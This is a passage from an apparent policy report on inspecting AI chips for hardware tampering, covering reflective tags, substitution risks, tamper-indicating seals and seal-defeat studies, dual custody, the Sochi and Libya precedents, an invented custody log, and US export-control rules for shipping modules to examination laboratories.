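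Glitter makes a tag much harder to forge. Sandia's reflective particle tag, designed for counting missiles under arms control treaties, consists of crushed crystals of a shiny iron mineral in a clear adhesive. A reading device lights the tag from at least two angles, and each angle produces a different pattern of bright spots, so a forger would have to position thousands of reflectors very accurately. Tolk found that experienced inspectors could reliably match instant prints by eye but could not detect the small shifts in a careful forgery. Sandia therefore used a computer to align the old and new images and subtract one from the other. The reading device must be within about a millimetre of its earlier position, or the reflections change too much.

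The tag's position also matters, and Fetter and Garwin recommend putting it on an essential part of the item, such as a tank's turret. Glitter on a module's heat sink would identify only the heat sink. It would be better to spread the glitter over the edge of the package and the board beside it, so that exchanging the package would break the pattern. The adhesive should crumble if someone tries to peel it off. Someone could in theory still replace the die inside the package, but this would take specialised equipment, and exchanging the whole module would be far easier.

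### At the rack

Based on these methods, inspectors could draw a serial number at random from the registry once they were inside the data center, since an earlier draw would give the operator time to prepare. If both sides contributed to the draw, the operator would also know that the inspectorate had not picked a module it had already tampered with. An inspectorate with a specific suspicion would have to name the module it wanted, and the operator would lose this assurance.

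The operator then tells the inspectors where the module is, and they go there at once and keep it in sight. Moving a customer's job to another chip may take a while, but the delay does little harm if nobody touches the server in the meantime.

While the module is still running, the inspectors send it a challenge and check the signature on the response. In NVIDIA's design, three of the five certificates come from driver software on the host computer, so the inspectors should bring their own copy of the root certificate. The operator's server carries the challenge and could pass it to another module, either elsewhere or in the same server, since many servers hold eight. Disconnecting the server from the network and removing the other modules would make this much harder. Better still, the inspectors could move the module to a small test server that both sides had examined beforehand and repeat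 the challenge there.

Next, a technician switches the module off and removes the heat sink. This exposes the package but could scratch or crack it, so the two sides should agree in advance who will remove the heat sink. The inspectors photograph the module from fixed angles, apply glitter and record its reflections. Each side keeps a copy of the images. The two sides then pack the module together and sign a list that includes its serial number and public key.

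A substitution could still occur at several points:

- **Before the visit.** An operator who has stolen an altered module's key could build a clean replacement that answers with it. A PUF response, delay map or glitter image from an earlier inspection might expose the replacement.
- **On the way to the rack.** The operator could lead the inspectors to a clean module with a forged label. The challenge should reveal this unless the operator can relay it or has stolen the key.
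- **On the workbench.** A technician could exchange modules while a hand or tool blocks the view. Both sides should clear the bench and keep other modules of the same model out of the room.
- **During the journey.** The two sides depend on the seals and packaging here, but can check the photographs and glitter on arrival.
- **At the laboratory.** The operator may fear that the inspectorate will swap in a doctored chip, so its representative should watch the laboratory repeat the identity checks before anyone opens the package.

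If the module is switched on again at the laboratory, malicious firmware could detect the unfamiliar machine and erase itself. The examiners would therefore want to copy the flash memory before sending another challenge.

### When the chip can no longer answer

Decapsulation, the removal of the package to expose the silicon, can end the chip's electronic identity. In a typical AI package, the die lies face down, with its circuits towards the wiring underneath. A laboratory can sometimes expose the back of the die and keep it working. To reach the circuits from the front, it has to separate the die from that wiring, which cuts off power and signals. The die can then no longer sign a challenge or produce a PUF response, and its delay map can no longer be measured. The glitter stays on the package, and the bare die looks much like every other die of its model.

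*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, considers a verifier who stops halfway and offers the chip's remains as evidence. If the chip's secrets no longer work, something else must link the remains to the original chip. The notes suggest a hardware watermark but say the idea needs more exploration. One commenter asks whether the factory could print a hash and attestation into the chip. But a factory normally prints the same pattern on every die of a model, so a printed mark would identify the manufacturer or the model, not the individual chip.

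The other options are inferred from how chips are made and opened, so an inspectorate would need to test them on cheaper chips first. The most obvious is continuous imaging. Both sides' cameras record the chip giving its last response, then follow the die until the first microscope image. Sawing a wafer into dies leaves small random nicks along their edges, which could help match one image to the next. But etching machines and electron microscopes have closed chambers, and delayering can take days. Someone would have to guard the chamber door whenever the die was out of sight, and compare its edges with earlier images when it came out.

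The laboratory could also mark the die. If the chip still works with its back exposed, an examiner could make a few laser pits there and immediately request one more signature from the chip, which would tie the mark to the key. Bauder's first principle suggests an irregular scatter of pits rather than a neat number, which anyone with a similar laser could copy. The mark would survive while the laboratory removed layers from the front, but not if it ground the die down from the back. The two sides would also have to agree on a spot where the laser could not destroy evidence.

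Reading the fused values under a microscope looks like the strongest way to show that the die examined came from the chip removed, because it doesn't depend on anyone having watched the die continuously. The examiners would find the fuses that store the serial number, read their bits, and compare the number with the registry. If they could also read the private key, they could check that it matched the public key that had verified the signature at the rack. A forger would then need another die with the same private key fused into it, which would probably require the manufacturer's help.

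This could fail for practical reasons. Some fuses change visibly when programmed, but others change so little that a microscope may not show it. The designer would have to reveal where the fuses are and how to decode them, and might refuse to let anyone read a key. A PUF best resists theft while the chip is running, but it would be no help at this stage because its identity comes from electrical behaviour that an image of the circuit does not capture.

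Retained fragments are weaker evidence. The laboratory could keep the board, the memory stacks and the rest of the package, with enough of the glitter intact to match the photographs from the rack. These would show that the laboratory had opened the right module, but not that the microscope images came from that module's die. A corner cut from the die before delayering would be more convincing, because its broken edge should fit the larger piece. The examiners would have to image that edge before removing any layers, and they would lose any circuits the cut passed through.

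The registry must then record the chip as destroyed. Shavit's directory would already need an update whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. The update is more urgent after destructive examination, particularly if the laboratory has read the private key, because anyone with a copy of the key could use the destroyed chip's identity to hide an undeclared chip.

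## Seals, packaging and dual custody

A module in a shipping box is switched off, so it cannot respond to a challenge, and nobody can compare its glitter with the photographs without opening the box. During the journey, the two sides have to rely on seals, packaging and the people guarding the box.

### How a seal works as evidence

*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) distinguishes locks, which keep people out, from seals, which only record that somebody got in. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that had studied seals for 15 years by then.

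A seal can serve as evidence only if its identity is hard to copy. Otherwise, an intruder could cut it off and replace it with a copy. The inspector records the seal's identity and condition when closing the box, usually with photographs, and whoever opens the box compares the seal with this record. The record should travel separately from the box, because a forger with both can make a matching replacement.

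Comparing a seal with its record is often the weakest step. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Tamper Indicating Seals* (2006) defines defeating a seal as opening it, then resealing with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. It describes this task as "mostly about fooling people, not beating hardware". A good seal therefore gives little protection if a tired inspector only glances at the serial number.

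### The IAEA's seals

The IAEA's traditional seal is a coin-sized metal seal. Nuclear Engineering International explains that a multistrand wire encircles the item, and a double copper cap snaps onto a metal base to close the loop. The IAEA adopted it in 1966 from a design that the US tax service used. Staff photograph random scratches on the inside of each seal before issuing it. After removing the seal, an inspector sends it back to Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. The seal is cheap and tough, but the result of the comparison is not available until long after the inspector has left the site.

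Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals for tampering on the spot. In the passive version, the inspector loops a bundle of plastic fibres through the closure, and a blade in the seal cuts some of them at random. Light sent through the bundle then produces a pattern of bright and dark spots. The inspector photographs this pattern and compares it with a second photograph taken at the next visit.

Electronic seals monitor a fibre loop continuously and log the time of each opening. The IAEA has started replacing its older electronic model with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, which would let a state check the seal's log without being able to forge an entry.

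The newest passive type is the field-verifiable passive seal. The IAEA says inspectors can attach it without tools and check it on site with a special reader, and that it will eventually replace all the metal seals. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2024), such a replacement must, among other things, have a unique identifier, resist counterfeiting, be hard to repair, and be quick to install and inspect.

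The IAEA verified 26,000 seals of all types in 2023, compared with 27,900 in 2021. Around 2006, it used about 30,000 passive (unpowered) seals and about 2,000 active (powered) seals a year.

| Seal | How inspectors check it | Suitability for a module in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Staff compare the scratches at headquarters | Poor, because nobody can fully check it at a handover |
| Passive fibre-optic | Inspector compares two photographs of the light pattern | Good, if the box has a suitable closure |
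| Electronic | Inspector reads a log of openings | Good on an outer case, but needs a battery |
| Field-verifiable passive | Inspector uses a reader on site | Probably the best choice for an inner box |

The ratings in the table are inferences, since the IAEA did not design these seals for chips. A module changes hands several times on its way to a laboratory, and each recipient would want to check the seals before signing for it. If the box was opened, an electronic seal would also record the time, which shows who had the box then.

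None of these seals removes the need for an escort. The IAEA still lists secure tracking of transport casks without an inspector present among its most urgent needs. Those casks hold nuclear material and weigh far more than a module, which one person could carry away.

### Packaging that shows entry anywhere

A seal protects only the closure, so an intruder might get in through the side of the box without touching the seal. Tamper-indicating packaging extends the protection to the whole surface. The IAEA keeps its surveillance cameras in tamper-indicating containers. In 2024, its inspectors in Canada also used a laser mapping system to verify casks of spent nuclear fuel.

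For a module, the simplest version would be a rigid box with a random pattern over its whole surface, such as glitter under a brittle coating. Both sides would photograph all six faces before departure and compare them on arrival. Inside the box, the module would need an antistatic bag, padding and a device that logs shocks and temperature. If the examiners later found a crack in the package, the log would help them decide whether the courier had dropped it.

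B-TREPID, a more elaborate kind of packaging that Vincent Immler and colleagues described in 2018, encloses a circuit board in a foil full of fine electrodes. Electronics inside measure the tiny capacitances between the electrodes, which vary at random from one foil to the next, much like the responses of a PUF. The electronics derive a cryptographic key from these capacitances each time they start, rather than storing it. If somebody drills through the foil, the capacitances change and the key is lost. The envelope needs no battery while it is switched off.

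Such envelopes normally protect equipment that operates inside them, so shipping a module in one would be an adaptation. The two sides could put a small measuring circuit in the box beside the module. The circuit would use its key to sign a random number from each side before departure, then repeat this at the laboratory. A valid signature there would be good evidence that this was the same envelope and that nobody had pierced it. An intruder could still cut the envelope open and alter the module, because the module works without the key, but could not then make the envelope sign correctly. False alarms would be a problem, because moisture or rough handling could also change the capacitances.

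Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips from enclosures that permanently disable the chip when somebody tries to break in. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, but think guarantees about future use require the self-disabling type. A self-disabling enclosure would be a liability in transit because an operator with something to hide could trigger it by striking the package, destroy some of the evidence and blame the courier.

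### How often testers have defeated seals

Johnston's team at Los Alamos tested seals in growing numbers over many years. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 passive seals, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security, and the team defeated every one with rapid, low-tech methods. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reports the same result for 94 seals, including electronic ones. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) assesses 198. By the time of a 2010 talk at the hacker conference ShmooCon, the total was 244. Over half of these were in use for critical applications, and 19%, or about 46 designs, had some role in nuclear safeguards.

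In one assessment reported by Los Alamos National Laboratory, defeating a seal took between three seconds and two hours, and the average was four minutes. More expensive seals took little longer to defeat, with each extra dollar of price adding less than one second on average.

These four results come from one team and its samples probably overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. The testers were specialists who could study a seal before attacking it, and the times presumably exclude that preparation. The studies do not measure how often anyone has defeated a seal in a real inspection, and they predate the IAEA's two newest seal types. Even so, an inspectorate would be unwise to assume that a seal can protect an unattended box overnight.

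Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, warns that any seal can be defeated and that manufacturers, vendors and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat. He adds that no single seal is best, because the choice depends on the adversary, the container, staff training and many other factors. The study of 79 seals, however, judged that minor, cheap changes could dramatically improve many of them.

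For chips, the most useful remedy would probably be to train inspectors. They could practise on a mixture of untouched seals and seals that a hostile team had opened and repaired, and the inspectorate could record how many of the repaired seals they detected. The inspectorate should also guard its unused seals and account for the broken ones, because both could help a forger.

Johnston's team also proposed changing what a seal stores. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of entry until somebody checks it, which gives the intruder time to hide or repair the sign. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) presents four devices that instead store secret information showing that nobody has entered, and erase it as soon as somebody does. The intruder then has nothing to repair and would have to guess the erased information. Immler's envelope uses much the same idea, with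 the key as the secret.

### Sochi, where the host controlled the building

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials got past the seals on doping samples inside an accredited laboratory. Each athlete's urine went into two glass bottles with Swiss-made caps that were supposed to be impossible to remove intact. The laboratory kept the bottles in a secure area, and foreign specialists worked there during the Games.

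In May 2016 the laboratory's former director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told *The New York Times* that staff had passed doped athletes' sample bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. He said officers of Russia's security service, the FSB, took the bottles away and brought them back open a few hours later. Staff then replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had supplied months earlier, and closed the bottles again.

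The World Anti-Doping Agency appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and he confirmed the scheme in two reports that year. Forensic examiners found scratches inside the caps that routine checks had missed. Some samples contained implausible amounts of salt, and two from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. Russian officials denied that the state had run a doping programme.

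Better bottles alone would not have solved the problem. The manufacturer redesigned them, but in January 2018, shortly before the next Winter Games, a laboratory in Cologne found a weakness in the new version, and the organisers went back to an earlier model. The bigger failure in Sochi was that the state whose athletes were being tested also controlled the laboratory's walls, its night shift and the building next door.

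Two sides that store a module in a laboratory should therefore inspect the whole storeroom beforehand, including the walls, floor and ceiling, and each should run its own camera there. They could also use laser curtains, which the IAEA had installed at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. These detect anything that enters a defined space, whether it comes through a door or a wall. Ideally the laboratory would be in a country that neither side controls.

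In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 of the 39 Russian athletes whose appeals it heard after Sochi, because it found the evidence against each of those 28 insufficient. It confirmed violations by the other 11. Proof that somebody had tampered with samples at the laboratory did not establish that a particular sample had been tampered with. Similarly, an operator might show that a laboratory had a hidden entrance and still be unable to prove that anybody had swapped the operator's module. Both sides should keep the broken seals and the packaging after the examination, so that they can still inspect them when the chip no longer exists.

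### What dual custody requires

In dual custody, neither side can reach the item without the other's presence or knowledge. The simplest arrangement uses two seals, two keys, two signatures and a rule for when one side is absent. The details below are a proposal, because no agreement yet sets them out for chips.

Each side puts its own seal on the box and keeps its own record of it. A single seal would protect only the side that supplied it, because that side could open the box and fit a spare. Each side may also suspect that the other's seals contain a transmitter or a hidden release. To reduce this worry, each side could bring ten identical seals and let the other choose one for the box and take several of the rest apart.

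Under dual custody, the storeroom or the case itself has two locks, and each side holds the key to one. Both sides must therefore be present to unlock it, and seals reveal an entry if somebody breaks the locks. The two people present must answer to different sides. The OPCW's 2003 exercise did not require this, because people could enter the archive in Rijswijk only in pairs, but both could have worked for the OPCW.

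At every handover, both sides sign a log entry that lists the time, the seal numbers and the condition of the box. As with the OPCW's list of samples, a signature would confirm only what the signer saw. Each side takes a copy immediately, so neither can rewrite the log later.

The hardest rule to write covers what happens when one side doesn't attend the opening. If either side could open the box whenever the other failed to appear, it would have a reason to delay the other's escort. But if neither could ever open it alone, the operator could block the examination by staying away. A workable compromise would keep the box sealed for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours. After that, an observer from a neutral state, named in advance by both sides, would take the absent side's place, check that side's seal against a copy of its record and film the opening. The absent side could still contest the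 condition of its seal, but not the fact that the opening went ahead. The waiting period would be paused if a side was absent because its representative had been refused a visa.

Dual custody cannot prevent a government from sending police to seize the box. The other side would have broken seals and an incomplete log as evidence of the seizure, which would be a good reason to stop the examination but would not recover the module.

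### Libya's nuclear equipment and documents

The removal of Libya's nuclear programme in 2004 is a rare example of sensitive hardware crossing a border under an international inspectorate's seal and then staying in another state's possession. Libya had renounced the programme in December 2003. The IAEA (2004) reported in January that its inspectors had listed and sealed the sensitive components and materials, and that US and British personnel had helped to take them out of the country. The items remained "under IAEA seal and oversight".

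Americans, Britons and Libyans spent almost five hours loading 17 pallets onto a US Air Force transport aircraft, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014). The cargo included centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. Inspectors measured some of the uranium as well as sealing it. In January they found natural uranium in one small cylinder and depleted uranium in another, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004). The cylinders then went to the United States, and the IAEA's analysis of samples from both agreed with the measurements.

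The nuclear weapon drawings had reached Washington by 24 January. Voice of America's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004) reported that they were under seal and that US experts would open them with UN officials present. The Acronym Institute also describes IAEA personnel watching the removal of IAEA seals from material in the United States. More than four years later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) recorded that the weapon documents were still under IAEA seal outside Libya, but did not name the country where they were kept.

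The Libyan case is a precedent for one part of dual custody, because the state with physical possession let the inspectorate attend the opening. It was an easy case because Libya, which had given the items up for good and was cooperating, had little reason to fear planted evidence or to insist on its own seals. A data center operator would have far more at stake.

Custody of the documents also started late. According to the Acronym Institute, Libya had given copies to Britain and the United States before the IAEA's visit in December 2003. The IAEA's seal could therefore protect the documents from later changes but could not show who had already read them. An operator worried about the keys and firmware in a module would have the same problem if it let anyone handle the module before sealing it.

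Holding the equipment also gave the United States some freedom in how to use it. The Mail & Guardian's *Libya's nuclear secrets unveiled in Tennessee* (2004) reports that US officials showed journalists about a dozen centrifuge casings at the Oak Ridge weapons plant in March 2004. Nothing suggests this broke the agreement with the IAEA, but a chip agreement should state whether the side holding a module may display it, photograph it or use it for anything else besides the agreed examination.

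### A custody log for one module

The log below is an invented example. The inspectors have chosen a module, and the two sides have agreed on a laboratory in a third country, about nine hours away by air. The module travels in an inner box inside a padded outer case. Each side puts a passive seal on each container, four in all. The inner box also has a self-measuring envelope, and the outer case has an electronic seal and a shock logger. If a customs officer has to open the outer case, the inner seals can stay intact.

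| Time and handover | Who holds the module | What both sides check and sign | What an undetected switch would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 10:05: rack to workbench | Operator's technician, with inspectors watching | Serial number, signed response to a challenge, position in the rack | A second module that can answer with the same key |
| Day 1, 11:30: workbench to inner box | Both teams together | Photographs, glitter image, two inner seals, envelope's first signature | A swap in front of both sides' cameras, before they record the glitter |
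| Day 1, 12:15: building to vehicle | Inspectorate's courier, with the operator's escort | Two outer seals, electronic seal, photographs of the case, start of shock log | Defeat of every seal and the envelope, plus a module with matching glitter |
| Day 1, 18:40: vehicle to airport store | Store manager, under two locks | Outer seals, electronic log, condition of the room | The same, plus both keys or another way into the room |
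| Day 2, 07:10: store to aircraft | Airline, with both escorts on the flight | Outer seals and electronic log just before loading | The same, plus help from somebody with access to the hold |
| Day 2, 16:30: aircraft to vehicle | Courier and escort | Outer seals, electronic log, shock log | The same as on the first drive, with both guards distracted or complicit |
| Day 2, 17:45: vehicle to laboratory vault | Laboratory, under two locks | Outer seals, electronic log, survey of the vault, both sides' cameras | The same, plus a hidden way in, as in Sochi |
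| Day 3, 09:00: vault to laboratory bench | Examiner, with both sides watching | All seals, envelope's second signature, glitter, photographs, serial number | A replacement good enough to pass every check, or a swap on the bench afterwards |

A cheat could alter the original module and put it back without copying the glitter, as long as the alteration left the glitter intact. This is the more worrying attack, because the module would still pass the identity checks on the bench. Only the seals, the envelope and the guards would protect against it.

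The case is out of both escorts' sight for more than 12 hours overnight in the airport store and for about nine hours on the flight. A prepared intruder could defeat the four passive seals in 16 minutes at the Los Alamos average of four minutes each, or in eight hours at two hours each, the longest time in that assessment. Both times are shorter than either period, so adding more seals of the same kind would not help much. It would be better to post a guard from each side at the store overnight and to let an escort keep the module in sight in the cabin. A module in its inner box might just be small enough for the cabin, although the outer case would probably have to go in the hold.

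The two sides also need to decide in advance what a failed check means. Suppose the electronic seal shows that somebody opened the outer case at 02:14 on the second day, when it was in the airport store. If both inner seals, the envelope and the glitter still match, the examiners could record the opening and continue. If an inner seal or the envelope also fails, they should stop before doing anything destructive. Neither the inspectorate nor the operator could then use findings from that module as proof of the operator's guilt or innocence.

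## Moving the chip across borders

The nine-hour flight in the example log needs permission from several governments. The country with the data center has to approve the module's export, and the country with the laboratory has to approve its import. The United States may also claim authority over the shipment, even if it never enters US territory, because US export controls cover most advanced AI chips wherever they are.

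### Permission to send the module

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can control NVIDIA chips made in Taiwan because its rules cover goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology. The rules apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a foreign country. Sending a module from a data center to a laboratory could be any of these, depending on where the two are.

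Whether the sender needs a licence depends mainly on the destination and on who owns the laboratory. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to several groups of countries, including China and others under US arms embargoes. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts some recipients there that are headquartered in the United States. This would make Singapore, which prepared the sample for the OPCW's 2003 exercise, a less convenient place for a chip laboratory. Most of western Europe is outside these groups, so a module could probably go to Vienna or Zurich without such a licence.

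A Chinese-owned laboratory in Zurich would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company is located. Moving a chip even a short distance from a Chinese data center to a Chinese laboratory might count as an in-country transfer, for which the Bureau normally refuses licences.

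The rules can also change quickly. The Bureau released the November rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect, although some shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period. A chip agreement should therefore apply the rules in force on the day the two sides seal the box.

Even with American permission, the operator's own government could still block the transfer. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. This law might cover a module with logs in its flash memory, depending on who the inspectors are.

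### Exceptions for inspections and replacement parts

US regulations contain a licence exception, known as GOV, for governments and international inspections. According to *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, GOV covers goods sent to the IAEA for nuclear safeguards and to the OPCW for chemical inspections. It does not cover a new AI inspectorate, which could not use the IAEA's exception because examining AI chips is not nuclear safeguards work.

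Even the IAEA and OPCW provisions cannot be used to send advanced chips to the most restricted destinations. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, in the July 2026 version, allows only the part of GOV that covers the US government's own use and programmes. An American agency could use this part to ship a module for its own official purposes or for a lawful programme with an international organisation, but not for someone else's shipment that it sponsors in name only.

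GOV also excludes "inspection samples collected in the U.S." under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention provides for off-site analysis, but the Senate approved ratification in 1997 on the condition that no sample collected in the United States be sent to a foreign laboratory. The United States might well insist on the same terms for chips, whose designs are among its most valuable industrial secrets.

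The exception for replacement parts, RPL, looks more useful because it remained available for advanced chips, even those sent to China. It has probably survived the November rule, which repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, because it predates the Diffusion Rule. The eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* lets a supplier send one new part for each old one if the equipment needs immediate repair. The original part must have been exported lawfully, so an operator could not use RPL to replace a smuggled chip.

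However, RPL was written for broken equipment, and it is unclear whether it covers a working module that inspectors have removed. The old part must be destroyed abroad or returned promptly to the supplier of the new one. Destroying the chip in a Vienna laboratory would meet this condition, but destroying it in a United States laboratory might not. Keeping a spare specimen under seal in case of a dispute would not meet it. RPL also forbids sending parts abroad to be stored for future use, so an inspectorate could not use it to keep replacements near the data centers it inspects.

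Without the exception, a replacement chip for a Chinese data center would need its own licence. A replacement for a data center elsewhere may also need one if the data center serves Chinese companies. The November rule requires a licence for chips going to any data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power in US chip rules. That is roughly 760 H200s, the successor to the H100. An agreement that promises operators a quick replacement should therefore include advance permission to ship it.

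### Circuit images and findings

US rules also control information needed to develop or produce advanced chips. A complete set of layer images would nearly reproduce the chip's layout, so sending it to China could well require a licence. It is less clear whether the rules would cover images that a foreign laboratory made itself, so an agreement should settle this beforehand.

If the examiners report only that they saw no alteration, they reveal nothing about how to make the chip and probably need no licence. An accusation is harder to communicate because the operator would want to see the suspicious circuit and its surroundings, and might need to see the same region of an unaltered chip for comparison.

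Watching the examination could also count as receiving controlled technology. GOV authorises the release of technology when foreign OPCW inspectors look at American equipment or discuss it at an inspection site. A chip agreement would need a similar provision, and it should cover the operator's representatives as well as the inspectors. Otherwise, an engineer from a Chinese data center might need a US licence to watch the laboratory take apart a chip from that data center.

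The simplest arrangement would be to keep the full images at the laboratory, on computers that neither side can access alone. Experts from both sides could study them there, and only findings and agreed extracts would leave.

### Immunity on the journey

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, samples and approved equipment that inspectors carry are exempt from customs duties. They are also inviolable, meaning that officials may not search or seize them, subject to the Convention's other provisions. This protection also applies when inspectors travel through other member states, which must help them do so.

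This protection covers only what members of the inspection team carry, so a case sent alone as air freight might lose it. It does not cover samples or equipment carried by observers, whom a state requesting a challenge inspection may send along. If a chip agreement used similar terms, the inspectorate's courier should formally carry the module, with the operator's escort alongside. A route through a country outside the agreement would have no protection.

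The rules for equipment are more detailed. The inspected state may check each item at the point of entry, with inspectors present, and may exclude anything that does not match the approved description or lacks authentication documents. It may also check the identity of equipment leaving the country. A chip agreement could apply these rules to the test server, cameras and seals that inspectors bring, since an operator might suspect that any of them hides a tool for altering the module.

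The Convention also provides for chartered aircraft. States issue standing diplomatic clearance numbers in advance, and the inspected state must provide parking and security and charge no landing fees. This would have avoided some of the delays in the OPCW's 2003 exercise. A charter for one module would be expensive, but the module would not have to spend the night in an airport store.

Under the IAEA's 1959 agreement on privileges and immunities, the agency's property is immune from search and confiscation wherever it is and whoever holds it. An IAEA box would therefore keep its immunity while an airline carried it, but a module inside that still belonged to the operator might not qualify. To protect the module, an agreement could transfer ownership to the inspectorate when both sides seal the box, or extend immunity to everything under the inspectorate's seal.

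An embassy could instead send the module in a diplomatic bag, which customs officers may not open or detain. This might suit the embassy checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose, but it would work poorly for dual custody, because the bag belongs to one government and the operator would be entrusting the evidence to the party it may fear most.

### If customs officers open the box

Without a treaty, a module crosses the border as ordinary, expensive electronics, and customs officers may want to inspect it. The sender should describe it accurately, because a vague label on an unusually well-sealed box would invite a search. The ordinary rules for temporary import may not cover it. The Istanbul Convention, the main treaty on the subject, lets goods enter duty-free if they leave again unchanged apart from normal wear, and a chip stripped of its layers could not meet that condition.

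Customs officers could also attend the packing and add their own seal. The TIR system for road freight works similarly. Officers in transit countries normally check the seal from the country of departure and leave the load closed. If an officer at the destination still has doubts, they might be able to resolve them by X-raying the case instead of opening it.

If the officer insists on opening the outer case, both escorts should watch and film, and the officer should sign the log with the time and reason. The escorts then close the case with spare seals whose identifiers both sides recorded before departure. The chain of custody remains unbroken because the inner seals are intact.

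If the officer wants to open the inner box too, the escorts should ask to return the shipment or store it under two locks while diplomats intervene. If the officer opens it out of their sight, the chain of custody is broken and destructive work should not begin.

If a broken seal always ended the case, an operator's government could protect a guilty operator by having customs officers cut the seals. If that government breaks the seals, the inspectorate should therefore report the incident and have the right to choose another module from the same site. Another module would be a poor substitute if only the original had been altered, so repeated breakages should count as a refusal to cooperate, even if the government calls them accidents. If the inspectorate's own government breaks the seals, the operator should be able to exclude the module from evidence.

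The US regulations on licence exceptions also allow the Bureau to stop a shipment at any stage and order its return or unloading at any port of call. If a module were unloaded at an unplanned airport, no storeroom would be ready for it, and the escorts might not have visas.

### The US laboratory test for chips bound for China

Since 15 January 2026, the United States has required each shipment of certain AI chips bound for China to pass through a qualified US laboratory for independent testing before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced this requirement for NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The Bureau now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

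The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 is within both limits, with a total processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

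The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must not be controlled by companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It must not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or profit from the export beyond its testing fee. The exporter names the laboratory, so the laboratory could be tempted to please a regular customer, but the Bureau can disqualify it at any time and for any reason.

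The laboratory must confirm four specifications: processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and the capacity of the memory in its package. It may test a representative sample of each batch, and it chooses the sample itself. The exporter cannot ship the batch until it has submitted the laboratory's certificate to the Bureau.

These tests check performance, and the rule does not require the laboratory to open or destroy any chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the testing as verifying "performance and security", but the rule lists no security tests. A chip with a small hardware Trojan could meet all four specifications. The rule also does not require seals or a custody record between the laboratory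 and the aircraft, so someone could swap chips after the test.

The precedent is therefore useful mainly for its rules on independence and sampling. The laboratory is supposed to be independent of the exporter and the buyer, but not of the US government, and the Chinese side has no role in choosing or watching it. A chip inspectorate would need a laboratory independent of both governments.

The detour through the United States also costs money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that they would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff on arrival. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government taxes the chips on import. An agreement should exempt modules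 that enter a country only for examination. Otherwise, an inspectorate might have to pay a quarter of the value of each chip it imports to examine.

Chinese demand for the H200 was strong, but Beijing was reluctant to allow purchases. investingLive, a news site for traders, reported in January that China would allow them only in "special circumstances" (*US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions*, 2026). Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had described China as "rejecting" the chip.

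Shipments were slow to start even though officials in Washington wanted them to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet in mid-July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

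In August, Beijing loosened its import restrictions enough for ByteDance and Tencent to receive their first Nvidia H200 chips, Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

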